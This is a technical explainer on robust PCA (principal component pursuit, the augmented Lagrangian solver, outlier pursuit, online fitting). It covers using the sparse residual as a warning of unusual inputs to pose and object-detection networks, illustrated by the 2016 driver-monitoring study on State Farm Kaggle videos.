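# Robust PCA residuals as a warning of unusual inputs to pose and detection networks

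## How pose and detection networks fail on unusual images

Robust principal component analysis (robust PCA) splits a table of data into mixtures of a few shared patterns and a small number of large departures from them. If the table contains images, the first part shows what the images have in common and the second shows what is peculiar to a few of them. *Cognitive Deep Machine Can Train Itself* (Lőrincz, Csákvári and colleagues, 2016) uses the second part as a warning of unusual inputs. It applies robust PCA to videos of car drivers and shows a frame where a large departure coincided with errors by two neural networks, one that locates body joints and one that finds hands.

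The system learns what a set of images have in common, then measures how much of an image remains after subtracting that common part. When the remainder is large, the system warns that a pose or detection network may make errors on the image.

Pose and detection networks already score their outputs, but because of how they compute these scores, a wrong output can still get a high score. This is the only reason a separate warning is useful.

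### What a pose network outputs

A pose network takes an image of a person and returns the position of each joint. Many do this through heat maps, one per joint. A heat map is a grid laid over the image, in which each cell holds a number for how strongly the network responds to that joint at that spot. The Budapest group used the network from *Convolutional Pose Machines* (Wei, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2016). Its first stage computes the maps from small patches of the image. Each later stage combines image features with the previous stage's maps, so a clear response at the shoulder can help settle an unclear one at the elbow. Every stage was trained to produce maps whose values peak at the joint's true position and fall off smoothly around it.

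The usual way to read a heat map is to find its highest cell, then take that cell's position as the joint's location and its height as the joint's score. Some networks compute the score differently. *SSP-Net* (2020), for example, sums the values in each two-by-two window of a normalised map and uses the largest sum. This sum is close to 1 for a single sharp peak and lower when the map is smooth or has several separate peaks. Both rules measure the shape of the map, so a sharp peak on the wrong person's elbow scores as high as an equally sharp peak on the correct person's.

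Gu, Chen and Yao (2023), in *On the Calibration of Human Pose Estimation*, tested how informative such scores are using mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure that rewards a network for giving higher scores to its more accurate poses. One common heat-map network reached an mAP of 72.4 with its own scores, 67.5 when they gave every pose the same score, and 75.6 when they used each pose's true accuracy as its score. The network's own scores therefore provided about three fifths of the improvement that perfect scores gave over constant ones.

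Part of the gap between score and accuracy arises even on ordinary images. Gu and colleagues show that if the marked positions of a joint scatter around the true one with standard deviation $\sigma$, even a perfectly trained heat-map network gives an expected score of $w^2/(\sigma^2 + w^2)$, where $w$ is the fixed width of the bump used as the training target. The expected accuracy is $l^2/(\sigma^2 + l^2)$, where the tolerance $l$ grows with the size of the person. With $\sigma = 2$ and $w = 2$, the expected score is 0.5 for a person of any size, but the expected accuracy is 0.9 for a large figure with $l = 6$ and 0.2 for a small one with $l = 1$.

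### What an object detector outputs

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector that works in two steps. First, one part of the network proposes regions that may contain an object (300 in the main tests). Then a second part adjusts the edges of each region and scores it for every known class and for "background", with the scores adding up to 1. Pascal VOC, a widely used image collection, has 20 known classes, including horse, cow and dog.

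A high score is weaker evidence than it looks because the scores must sum to 1. It means that one entry has most of that total and the other twenty share the rest. An animal that belongs to none of the classes still gets scores that sum to 1 over the same entries. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) explains that a detector's output keeps only the score of the most likely class by default, so the second-highest score is usually lost as well.

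Whoever deploys a detector then has to set a confidence threshold and discard the boxes below it. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) mentions 0.5 as an example, and Ren and colleagues used 0.6 for their sample pictures. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, an object with no box above the threshold is missing from the output, and the output contains no score for the omission. The detector also gives no probability that an apparently empty region is empty, according to *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025). Low scores can therefore flag doubtful boxes, but not objects for which the detector produced no box.

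A detector is calibrated if its scores match its hit rate, so that about 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. The 2025 review of calibration metrics reports that detectors built on deep networks are miscalibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar images. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* fitted a correction to the scores after training, which brought them much closer to the actual chance of being correct. But such a correction is fitted to labelled examples and may not hold for images unlike them.

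A detector can produce hundreds of scored boxes for one image, as *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) notes, so getting a single measure of how suspect the whole image is requires a rule for combining them.

### The horse that became a cow and a dog

In a small demonstration, Lőrincz and colleagues cut a horse out of a photograph along its outline and pasted it into other scenes, leaving the whole animal visible. They tested the images on a Faster R-CNN detector trained on Pascal VOC. With the horse beside a road, the detector's top prediction was still "horse". It changed to "cow" when they mirrored the horse from left to right, and to "dog" when they put the horse at the bottom of an office desk.

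They attributed the errors to context. A network trained on photographs learns the settings in which animals appear as well as their shapes, and photographs show cows crossing roads and dogs in offices. This explanation fits the dog result well but the cow result less well, because they report that mirroring the animal changed the label from "horse" to "cow", and a road had not previously been enough to produce "cow".

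The example covers only one horse and one detector design from 2015. The group selected the pictures and did not count how often the label stayed the same. It is also unclear whether the detector had trained on the original photograph, because the horse was in the training set according to the text, but the picture came from a different collection, MS COCO, according to the caption. Larger tests on real photographs came later. In *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the mAP of a Faster R-CNN detector fell from 40.6% on ordinary test images to 27.0% on objects in unusual surroundings.

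### Unusual, out-of-distribution and wrong

The detector may have failed on the horse under the desk because the picture was unusual, but being unusual and causing a failure are separate facts about an image. The term "out-of-distribution" is often confused with both.

An image is unusual if it departs from a chosen reference set of images. An out-of-distribution input is an image drawn from a different distribution than the network's training images. A network failure is an output that is wrong by the task's own measure, which can be strict. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studied a detector of airport runways and counted a whole image as failed if it had one false box or one missed runway. A predicted box matched a true box only if their overlap was at least 70% of the area that the two boxes cover together.

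Each of these can occur without the other two.

- **Unusual only.** Dario and colleagues also built a check that measures properties such as brightness in each incoming image and flags values at the extremes of the training data, for example beyond a 1% limit. A limit like that can be expected to flag some of the training images themselves. A very bright training image is unusual, but it is not out-of-distribution, and if the detector finds the runway then nothing has failed.
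- **Out-of-distribution only.** The Budapest group's pose network had trained mostly on people seen from the front, while the camera in the car filmed drivers from the passenger's seat. A frame of a driver with both hands on the wheel is then out-of-distribution for the network. It is quite ordinary by comparison with the rest of the video, and Lőrincz and colleagues found the network's performance on side views reasonable.
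- **Failure only.** Wei and colleagues report that their pose network fails mainly when several people are close together. Such scenes are common in MPII, one of the collections on which they trained and tested it, so a crowded photograph can be neither unusual nor out-of-distribution and still defeat the network.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows that whether an image is unusual only loosely predicts whether a network gets it wrong. The paper tests a classifier of small photographs, which gives one label per image and no boxes or joints. Brightening the test images by factors of 2, 3 and 4 reduced accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% respectively. The classifier still labelled one cat "cat" at the highest factor, but it labelled a frog "ship" with no brightening. It also got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong.

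The same experiment shows that "out-of-distribution" is hard to define. The classifier is still right four times in five at factor 2, so it is unclear whether those images should count. Guérin and colleagues argue that there is no objective place to draw the line, and that only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution. Failure is better defined, since anyone with the correct answers can check for it.

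*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the many detection methods based on a network's internal features test whether those features are far from the ones seen in training, which measures how unusual an image is rather than where it came from. The robust PCA residual, the remainder after subtracting a shared part, also measures unusualness. It can indicate out-of-distribution status or failure only to the extent that unusualness correlates with them.

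### Counting hits and false alarms

The same few counts describe how well a warning works, whatever it is meant to catch. Suppose a method gives each image a score, with higher scores for more unusual images, and warns when the score is above a threshold. Suppose also that the network processes fourteen frames and misreads four of them. Those four have scores of 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the ten it reads correctly have scores of 7, 5, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1.

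With a threshold of 5.5, the method flags three of the four misread frames (a detection rate of 75%) and one of the ten correct ones (a false-alarm rate of 10%). Lowering the threshold to 2.5 flags all four misread frames but raises the false-alarm rate to 40%.

AUROC summarises the scores without the need to choose a threshold. It is the probability that a random target case scores higher than a random non-target case, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The fourteen frames give 4 × 10 = 40 pairs. The misread frame has the higher score in 35 of them, so the AUROC is 35/40 = 0.875. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability defined above.

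An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing what the score was meant to detect. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) computes it for separating in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs, as is common. A score could separate these very well and still miss most of a network's failures, if those failures occur on familiar-looking images.

### Ordinary PCA and what it leaves over

The simplest way to find what images share is ordinary principal component analysis (PCA). The reference set is arranged as a matrix with one row per pixel and one column per image. PCA subtracts the mean image $\mu$ from each column, then finds the direction along which the resulting columns vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on, and keeps the first few. These leading directions are patterns of pixels that brighten and darken together, and they span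 a subspace.

For a new image $x$, with the leading directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, the projection residual is

$$r = (x - \mu) - UU^{\top}(x - \mu).$$

The term $UU^{\top}(x - \mu)$ is the mixture of the leading patterns closest to the mean-subtracted image, and $r$ is the part of that image the mixture does not reproduce. The length of $r$ can serve as the score.

In a simple example with two-pixel images, the reference set is (10, 10), (20, 20) and (30, 30). The mean is (20, 20), and the one leading direction is the diagonal, along which both pixels change equally. A new image (24, 24) lies on the diagonal, so its residual is zero. The image (30, 10) lies off the diagonal and has a residual of (10, −10), with a length of about 14.

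Ordinary PCA chooses its directions to minimize the sum of squared residuals over the reference set, and squaring gives a single very large deviation enormous weight. Lőrincz and colleagues note that the method breaks down when the data contain a few gross outliers. If one faulty image, (20, 120), is added to the three above, the mean moves to (20, 45) and the leading direction swings from the diagonal to almost parallel to the second pixel's axis. Another image with the same fault, (20, 100), then leaves a residual of only about 1.5, while the ordinary image (30, 30) leaves one of about 10.

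## Splitting images into a low-rank part and a sparse residual

Robust PCA stops a faulty image from tilting the subspace by putting large deviations in a separate matrix. It splits the matrix $X$, whose columns are the $n$ images of $m$ pixels each, into $X = L + S$. Each column of the low-rank part $L$ is a mixture of patterns the images share. The sparse residual $S$ has only a few nonzero entries, which can be any size.

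Infinitely many pairs of $L$ and $S$ add up to $X$, including the useless one where $L = X$ and $S = 0$. Ideally, we would choose the pair where $L$ has the fewest patterns and $S$ has the fewest non-zero entries, but finding it means searching through too many combinations. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009) proved in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* that a much easier problem often has the same answer.

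### The convex program

They call the easier problem principal component pursuit:

$$\min_{L,S}\ \|L\|_* + \lambda\|S\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad X = L + S.$$

The second term uses the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $S$. The first term is the nuclear norm, a similar sum over patterns instead of entries. Any matrix can be written as a sum of patterns using its singular value decomposition (SVD). Each pattern is the product of an image, a list of weights (one per frame), and a positive number called the singular value, which measures the pattern's strength. The image and the list of weights are each scaled to have Euclidean length 1. The rank of the matrix is the number of non-zero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum.

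Sums of sizes are a good substitute for counts because minimising them sets many values to exactly zero. With a squared penalty, reducing a value from 50 to 49 lowers the penalty by 99, but reducing one from 1 to 0 lowers it by only 1, so there is little benefit in removing small values. With a plain sum, both reductions lower the penalty by 1. The program is also convex, so any local minimum a solver finds is also a global minimum.

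The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the method penalizes the sparse residual relative to the low-rank part. Candès and colleagues use $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$ and do not tune it to the data. Their proof works for a range of values, and they chose a simple one.

### A four-pixel example

Suppose a camera records five frames of four pixels. Every frame reads (10, 10, 20, 20), except that the first pixel of frame five reads 60:

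$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 10 & 10 & 10 & 60 \\ 10 & 10 & 10 & 10 & 10 \\ 20 & 20 & 20 & 20 & 20 \\ 20 & 20 & 20 & 20 & 20 \end{pmatrix}$$

Ordinary PCA first subtracts the mean frame, (20, 10, 20, 20). This leaves (−10, 0, 0, 0) for each of the first four frames and (40, 0, 0, 0) for the fifth. All five lie along the first pixel's axis, so that axis is the leading component. Because this component includes the fault as if it were normal variation, PCA reproduces every frame perfectly with one component, and the projection residual is zero even for the faulty frame.

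Robust PCA with $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.447$ gives the intended answer. Every column of $L$ is (10, 10, 20, 20), and $S$ has a single non-zero entry, 50, at the first pixel of frame five. The nuclear norm of this $L$ is 70.7, and the deviation adds 0.447 × 50 = 22.4, for a total of 93.1. Leaving the deviation in $L$ would require a second pattern and raise the total to 120.4.

Beating one alternative doesn't prove that 93.1 is the minimum. Lin, Chen and Ma (2010), in *The Augmented Lagrange Multiplier Method for Exact Recovery of Corrupted Low-Rank Matrices*, give conditions that settle it. There must be a matrix $Y$ that satisfies both norms at once:

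- For the $\ell_1$ norm, $Y$ must equal $\lambda$ where $S$ is positive, and no entry may be larger than $\lambda$ in size where $S$ is zero.
- For the nuclear norm, $Y$ must have the form $uv^{\top} + W$. Here $u$ and $v$ are the image and the weights of the one pattern in $L$, and $W$ is at right angles to both and has no singular value above 1.

Such a matrix exists in this example. It has 0.447 at the deviating entry and values between 0.06 and 0.30 elsewhere, and the only non-zero singular value of its $W$ is 0.36.

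This check doesn't depend on the size of the deviation, so robust PCA would isolate a deviation of 5 or 5,000 as well as one of 50. The result does depend on $\lambda$. Below about 0.22, the program puts the entire video into $S$, and above 0.99 it starts moving the deviation back into $L$.

Robust PCA did not subtract a mean here because the constant background is itself the shared pattern. Subtracting the mean frame first would have introduced an error, since the fault had raised the mean of the first pixel from 10 to 20. Mateos and Giannakis (2011), in *Robust PCA as Bilinear Decomposition with Outlier-Sparsity Regularization*, warn against centring contaminated data this way and instead estimate the centre together with the subspace and the deviations.

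### When the split is exact

Some matrices have no single correct split. A matrix with one non-zero entry is both sparse and rank one, so it could belong to either part. A deviation that fills a whole column is also a problem. If it is the exact negative of that column of $L$, the two cancel, leaving only zeros in that column of the data.

Candès and colleagues exclude the first case with a condition called incoherence. Let $r$ be the rank of the true low-rank part, and let the columns of $U$ and $V$ hold the images and the frame weights of its patterns. The condition, with parameter $\nu$, is

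$$\max_i \|U^{\top}e_i\|^2 \le \frac{\nu r}{m}, \qquad \max_j \|V^{\top}e_j\|^2 \le \frac{\nu r}{n}, \qquad \|UV^{\top}\|_\infty \le \sqrt{\frac{\nu r}{mn}}.$$

The vector $e_i$ picks out pixel $i$, so the first inequality limits how much of the patterns can be concentrated in any one pixel. The second does the same for frames, and the third limits the largest entry of $UV^{\top}$. The smallest $\nu$ can be is 1, when the patterns are spread evenly. The four-pixel background has $\nu = 1.6$ because two pixels are brighter than the others. A background that lit up only one pixel would have $\nu = 4$.

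They exclude the second case by assuming that the non-zero entries of $S$ fall in random positions. For matrices that satisfy both assumptions, their theorem says that principal component pursuit recovers $L$ and $S$ exactly, with probability at least $1 - c\max(m,n)^{-10}$ for a constant $c$, provided that

$$r \le \frac{\rho_r \min(m,n)}{\nu\,(\log \max(m,n))^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|S\|_0 \le \rho_s\, mn,$$

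where $\|S\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries and $\rho_r$ and $\rho_s$ are positive constants. A fixed share of the pixels can therefore be wrong by any amount.

This guarantee is weak for a short video. For 200 frames of 25,344 pixels each, the squared logarithm of the pixel count is about 103, so the rank can be at most about $1.9\rho_r/\nu$. The theorem does not give a value for $\rho_r$, and unless $\rho_r$ is above one half, the guarantee does not cover a background that never changes, which has rank one.

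The assumption of random positions also fails in video, since people and cars fill connected regions. Candès and colleagues acknowledge this, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Transformed ℓ1 Regularizations for Robust Principal Component Analysis*. Other guarantees instead require that only a limited share of the entries in each row and column of $S$ be non-zero. According to Cai, Liu and Yin (2021), in *Learned Robust PCA*, the convex program is exact if that share is below a constant times $1/(\nu r)$. For images, this means that no pixel can deviate in too many frames and no frame in too many pixels.

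The evidence for using the method on images is therefore mostly experimental. Candès and colleagues built random square matrices with 500 to 3,000 rows and a rank equal to 5% of the number of rows, then corrupted 10% of the entries. The program found the correct rank and the correct number of corrupted entries every time, with a relative error in $L$ of about two millionths.

They then applied it to 200 frames from an airport camera. $L$ contained the hall, including one person who never moved, and $S$ contained the people walking through. In a second video, of a lobby where the lighting changed sharply, $L$ contained the main lighting changes and $S$ contained the movement. They judged both results by eye, because nobody knows the true split of a real video.

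### The algorithm, step by step

General-purpose solvers for convex problems cannot handle matrices of this size. Lin and colleagues put their limit at around 100 rows and columns on an ordinary computer of the time. Their own method, the inexact augmented Lagrangian method, replaces the strict requirement $X = L + S$ with two extra terms:

$$\|L\|_* + \lambda\|S\|_1 + \langle Y,\, X-L-S\rangle + \frac{\beta}{2}\|X-L-S\|_F^2.$$

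The matrix $Y$ is the multiplier, which holds a weight for the mismatch between $L + S$ and $X$ at each entry. The bracket multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and sums the results. The squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries, so the last term penalises the total mismatch, with weight $\beta$.

1. **Start.** Set $S = 0$ and $\beta = 1.25/\|X\|_2$, where $\|X\|_2$ is the largest singular value of $X$. Set $Y$ to $X$ divided by the larger of $\|X\|_2$ and $\|X\|_\infty/\lambda$, where $\|X\|_\infty$ is the largest entry in size.
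2. **Shrink the singular values.** Compute the SVD of $X - S + Y/\beta$. Subtract $1/\beta$ from every singular value, replace negative results with zero, and multiply the pieces back together. The result is the new $L$.
3. **Shrink the entries.** Compute $X - L + Y/\beta$ and move every entry towards zero by $\lambda/\beta$, stopping at zero. The result is the new $S$.
4. **Update the multiplier.** Add $\beta(X - L - S)$ to $Y$, which raises the price wherever the two parts still fail to add up to the data.
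5. **Repeat.** Go back to step 2, first multiplying $\beta$ by 1.6 if $S$ has almost stopped changing. Stop when the mismatch is less than one ten-millionth of the size of $X$ and $S$ has settled.

Steps 2 and 3 each solve exactly for one matrix while everything else stays fixed. The "exact" version of the method repeats these two steps until both matrices settle before updating the multiplier. Lin and colleagues proved that one pass through the steps per update is enough for convergence, as long as $\beta$ never decreases and does not grow too fast (the sum of $1/\beta$ over all iterations must be infinite). The proof gives no rate of convergence.

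In the four-pixel example, $S$ already has its only non-zero entry in the right place after the first round. The matrix in step 2 is a multiple of $X$ with singular values of 128.5 and 53.1. The method subtracts 68.2 from each and sets negative results to zero, which leaves 60.3 and 0, so $L$ has rank one. In step 3 the threshold is 30.5, and only the first pixel of frame five exceeds it. The value of $S$ at that pixel is about 30 after this round, and further rounds bring it to 50.

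### What each round costs

The SVD in step 2 takes almost all the time. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Principal Component Analysis via ℓ0 Alternating Minimization* that a full SVD takes on the order of $mn\min(m,n)$ operations. For the airport video, that is about a billion. Step 3 takes only a few operations to shrink each of the five million entries.

Step 2 discards every singular value below $1/\beta$, so a solver can save time by computing only the $p$ largest. This takes on the order of $mnp$ operations, about 25 million for the airport video if $p = 5$. Lin and colleagues predict $p$ from the number of singular values kept in the previous round.

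The number of rounds affects running time just as much. An early method needed about 10,000 rounds, and Lin and colleagues report that it took eight hours on a matrix with only 800 rows. For the airport video, Candès and colleagues used a method related to the inexact one but with a stronger convergence guarantee, which took 806 rounds and about 43 minutes. They note that the inexact method finds a visually similar split in fewer than 50 rounds.

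Some non-convex solvers avoid the repeated SVD, although others, such as the method of Lyu and colleagues, still compute a partial SVD in every round. Those that avoid it fix the rank $r$ in advance and write $L = AB^{\top}$, where $A$ has $r$ columns of pixels and $B$ has $r$ columns of frame weights. The product's rank cannot exceed $r$, so the solver doesn't need to shrink singular values and can improve $A$ and $B$ by gradient descent. The learned solver of Cai and colleagues does the same after a single SVD at the start, and it learns its step sizes and shrinking thresholds from example matrices from the same application.

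Cai and colleagues compare the methods on square matrices with $n$ rows. The last column of the table gives the largest share of each row and column that can deviate, up to a constant factor. The symbol $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of $L$.

| Method | Operations per round | Share of deviating entries allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Convex program | order of $n^3$ or more | $1/(\nu r)$ |
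| Alternating projections (non-convex) | order of $n^2r^2$ | $1/(\nu r)$ |
| Scaled gradient descent (non-convex) | order of $n^2r$ | $1/(\nu r^{3/2}\kappa)$ |
| Learned robust PCA | about $3n^2r + 3n^2$ | $1/(\nu r^{3/2}\kappa)$ |

The learned method and scaled gradient descent need the same order of computation as a partial SVD, but with a much smaller constant. Cai and colleagues say the constant for an SVD is often in the hundreds. In exchange, both methods' guarantees cover fewer deviations, and the user of the learned method has to know the rank. Cai and colleagues warn that the learned method may perform worse if the rank is badly wrong. This is a drawback for a warning system because nobody can say in advance how many patterns a camera's normal view contains.

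### Allowing for noise

Real cameras add a little noise to every pixel, so no exact split into a low-rank and a sparse matrix exists. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, therefore allow a small mismatch. They minimise the same two norms but require only that $\|X - L - S\|_F \le \delta$, where $\delta$ is a limit on the total noise. An equivalent form, which Sprechmann, Bronstein and Sapiro (2012), in *Learning Robust Low-Rank Representations*, use, adds the mismatch as a squared-error term:

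$$\min_{L,S}\ \tfrac12\|X-L-S\|_F^2 + \lambda_*\|L\|_* + \lambda\|S\|_1.$$

The data now split into a low-rank part $L$, a sparse part $S$ and noise. For a given $L$, the best $S$ comes from shrinking every entry of $X - L$ towards zero by $\lambda$. Entries smaller than $\lambda$ in absolute value become zero in $S$ and count as noise.

Under the same conditions as before, Zhou and colleagues proved that the error in $L$ and $S$ is at most proportional to the noise. For an $n \times n$ matrix, the combined error is no more than $(8\sqrt5\,n + \sqrt2)\,\delta$, and *Fast First-Order Methods for Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (2011) states a bound of the same kind for rectangular matrices. The constant is so large that the result is of little use for estimating the error in a particular video. With 400 rows, the bound is around 7,000 times the noise. The result does establish that a tiny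 amount of noise cannot cause an arbitrarily large error.

The squared-error form makes it easier to see why large deviations no longer dominate the fit. Mateos and Giannakis show that, for deviations affecting whole images, including a separate outlier term is equivalent to changing how the fit penalises the residual. The new penalty, known as Huber's loss, is the square of the residual's length up to a cutoff and grows linearly beyond it. With a cutoff of 9, a residual of length 45 adds 729 to the objective instead of 2,025. Beyond the cutoff, a larger residual has no more influence on the fitted subspace.

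Shrinking makes the surviving entries of $S$ too small. Lyu and colleagues raise this as an objection to $\ell_1$ methods in general, but it applies mainly to the squared-error form. With the strict requirement $X = L + S$, the four-pixel example returned exactly 50. Lyu and colleagues' alternative keeps entries above a threshold at full size and sets the rest to zero. This makes the problem non-convex, so the method may not find the best solution. The user also has to supply the rank.

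### Marking whole images instead of pixels

The $\ell_1$ norm treats each pixel separately, so the result is a map of deviating pixels. A warning system needs to know which images deviate. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, change the program to answer that question directly:

$$\min_{L,C}\ \|L\|_* + \lambda\|C\|_{1,2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad X = L + C.$$

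The new norm $\|C\|_{1,2}$ is the sum of the lengths of the columns of $C$. Minimizing it sets entire columns to zero, just as minimizing the $\ell_1$ norm sets individual entries to zero. The images whose columns remain non-zero are the outliers.

Outlier pursuit, applied to the four-pixel video with $\lambda = 0.6$, gives zero columns for frames one to four and the column (53.7, 3.7, 7.4, 7.4) for frame five. It finds the right frame but not the right pixel, because it splits the frame into a dimmed copy of the background, (6.3, 6.3, 12.6, 12.6), and everything else. Xu and colleagues explain that this is unavoidable, because an image that can be wrong in every pixel contains no reliable evidence of what it should have looked like. The method recovers the subspace of the normal images and the list of outliers, but not the normal version of an outlier.

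Their guarantee limits the share $\gamma$ of outlying images to

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{9}{121\,\nu r}.$$

The parameter $\nu$ now measures only how evenly the patterns are spread over the normal images. Even in the best case, $\nu = r = 1$, the guarantee allows only about 7% of images to be outliers, and with ten patterns it allows about 0.7%. The program works in this small example even though one frame in five is an outlier, which is far outside the guarantee. Xu and colleagues also show that without further assumptions no method can succeed once the share of outliers reaches $1/(r+1)$.

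Outlier pursuit suits an image-level warning best if most images in the reference set are clean and a few are entirely different, such as frames from a covered lens. It gives each image a single value, the length of its column in the residual. Unlike the pixel version, it can handle an image in which every pixel is wrong.

Treating whole frames as outliers works poorly for scenes where something is always moving. Nearly every frame of the airport video has someone walking through it, so nearly every frame would be an outlier and the guarantee would not apply. The pixel version handles these scenes better because each person covers only a small part of the frame. Mateos and Giannakis also point out that computer vision applications may need to discard a few bad pixels and keep the rest of the image. To get an image-level warning from the pixel version, the entries in each column of $S$ must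 be combined into a single number.

### New images and the two kinds of residual

All the programs so far need the whole matrix at once. Adding one new frame and solving again could take minutes, which is no use for a live warning. Sprechmann and colleagues instead learn the patterns once, store them as the columns of a matrix $U$, and fit each new image $x$ separately:

$$\min_{s,o}\ \tfrac12\|x - Us - o\|_2^2 + \tfrac{\lambda_*}{2}\|s\|_2^2 + \lambda\|o\|_1.$$

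The vector $s$ gives the amount of each pattern in the image, and $o$ is the sparse residual for this image. The solver alternates between fitting $s$ to $x - o$ and shrinking the entries of $x - Us$ to get a new $o$.

Suppose the system has learned the four-pixel background as its only pattern, scaled to length 1, and receives the frame (60, 10, 20, 20). Let $\lambda = 9$ and $\lambda_* = 0$. The first fit, with $o = 0$, is an ordinary projection and gives a background of (15, 15, 30, 30), because the bright pixel raises the whole background estimate. This leaves a residual of (45, −5, −10, −10), and shrinking each entry toward zero by 9 gives $o$ = (36, 0, −1, −1). The second fit subtracts this $o$ from the frame before projecting, so the background falls to (11.8, 11.8, 23.6, 23.6) and $o$ becomes (39.2, 0, 0, 0). With further repetition, the values settle at a background of (11, 11, 22,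 22) and $o$ = (40, 0, 0, 0). With $\lambda = 0.9$, $o$ would settle at (49, 0, 0, 0), closer to the true deviation of 50.

The vector (45, −5, −10, −10) from the first fit is the projection residual, computed here without subtracting a mean. The error from one bad pixel has spread into all four entries. The sparse residual (40, 0, 0, 0) comes from fitting the background and the deviations together, which keeps the error in that pixel.

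The projection residual and the sparse residual also respond differently to small changes across the whole image. If every pixel of the background brightens by 1, the frame becomes (11, 11, 21, 21). Its projection residual is (0.4, 0.4, −0.2, −0.2), but its sparse residual is zero at either value of $\lambda$. The subspace for a projection residual can come from ordinary or robust PCA, but learning it robustly does not make the residual sparse.

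Even the alternating solver may be too slow for live video. Sprechmann and colleagues also trained a neural network with a fixed number of layers, each of which performs one iteration of the solver. They report that the network is several orders of magnitude faster than exact robust PCA, with almost no loss in performance.

A fixed subspace goes out of date if the normal view changes, for instance as daylight fades. Robust subspace tracking updates it as images arrive. *Robust Subspace Learning* (Vaswani, Bouwmans and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual setup. The first subspace comes from running robust PCA on a short opening stretch of video, or ordinary PCA if that stretch is known to be clean. The method relies on the subspace changing slowly. It uses the current subspace to separate the sparse deviations from each new image, then updates the subspace with the cleaned image.

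In the version by Sprechmann and colleagues, the update refits $U$ to all the cleaned images so far and can give older ones less weight. If the weight falls by 2% with each frame, an image from 100 frames ago counts for about 13% as much as the newest one. With a slower decay, the system keeps comparing new images with the opening ones for longer. A faster decay helps it adapt to changes in light, but it then compares each new image mainly with the last few seconds.

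## The 2016 driver-monitoring system that used the residual as a warning

Lőrincz and colleagues worked on complete recordings, so they did not have to track a changing view. They wanted to show that general-purpose networks can correct and retrain one another in a narrow setting, using a few rules about that setting. Their combined system, the Cognitive Deep Machine, uses robust PCA to flag what is unusual, two networks to find the driver's arms and hands, and rules to settle disagreements.

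### One video per driver

The data came from State Farm Distracted Driver Detection, a Kaggle data-science competition that ended on 1 August 2016. Contestants sorted photographs of drivers into ten classes, such as "drinking", "operating radio" and "safe driving". According to *Keep Your AI-es on the Road* (2020), the labelled set has 22,424 images of 640 × 480 pixels and shows only 26 people. A Kaggle user, Gilberto Titericz Junior, had reassembled the images into one video per driver, averaging about 860 frames each.

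These videos suit robust PCA well because a few shared patterns can reproduce most of the picture. The view through the window is pale and hazy, and the seat, dashboard and driver's body barely move. The group converted each video to greyscale and decomposed it separately, using the software's default parameters. A frame could therefore be unusual only compared with the rest of the same driver's video.

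This also made the analysis retrospective. The residual of frame 300 depends partly on later frames, which a system in a moving car would not yet have. Methods for new images already existed. Storer (2009), for example, fits one subspace to all the training images and many smaller ones to random samples of the data, then uses the reconstruction errors of the smaller ones to find gross outliers in an unseen image. The 2016 system has no such step. That hardly matters for collecting training examples, which can be done after the drive, but it means the group did not demonstrate a live warning.

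### What landed in the residual

The group shows four frames, each split into a low-rank part and a sparse residual. In a frame labelled "operating the radio", the residual contains the driver's right hand on the dashboard. In the other three, it contains, respectively, a hand holding a phone, a hand holding a paper cup, and a hand raised to get the passenger's attention. The low-rank part fills in the area behind the hand with a mixture of the shared patterns. Unusual head and body positions can also end up in the residual.

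Most of the deviations lasted only a short part of an activity. With ten classes of roughly equal size, each activity takes up about 86 frames of a driver's video, which may be long enough for a steady posture to become one of the shared patterns. The residual is therefore better at picking out brief movements than whole activities.

The residual $S$ also does not identify objects. A cup appears in it as a patch of pixels, and an object detector is needed to name it. Lőrincz and colleagues found object detection relatively weak on these images, because hands often hide part of the object and few training datasets show objects being held.

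### The program as written and as solved

Lőrincz and colleagues give the squared-error form of robust PCA, but report solving it with the inexact augmented Lagrangian method of Lin and colleagues. That method instead solves the exact form, which has one weight instead of two and does not allow for noise.

The exact and noisy programs leave different things in the residual. Suppose that in the four-pixel video the third pixel of frame five reads 21 instead of 20, in addition to the large fault in the first pixel. The exact program with the usual weight puts both deviations, 50 and 1, in $S$. A noisy program that leaves entries below 9 out of $S$ would keep the 50 and treat the 1 as noise. In a real video, the exact program puts any camera noise that does not fit the shared patterns into $S$, so counting the non-zero pixels in $S$ would be a poor way to score a frame.

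It is also unclear how the "default parameters" affected the residual. The group links to a blog post with a Python version of the solver, and the copy on notebook.community, *robust matrix decomposition*, sets $\lambda$ to 0.01 whatever the size of the video. The usual choice, $1/\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$, would be 0.0018 for frames of 640 × 480 pixels, so 0.01 would move deviations out of the residual and into $L$. For frames of 64 × 48 pixels, the usual choice would be 0.018, so 0.01 would have the opposite effect. The group says only that it used low-resolution images, so the direction of the effect is unknown.

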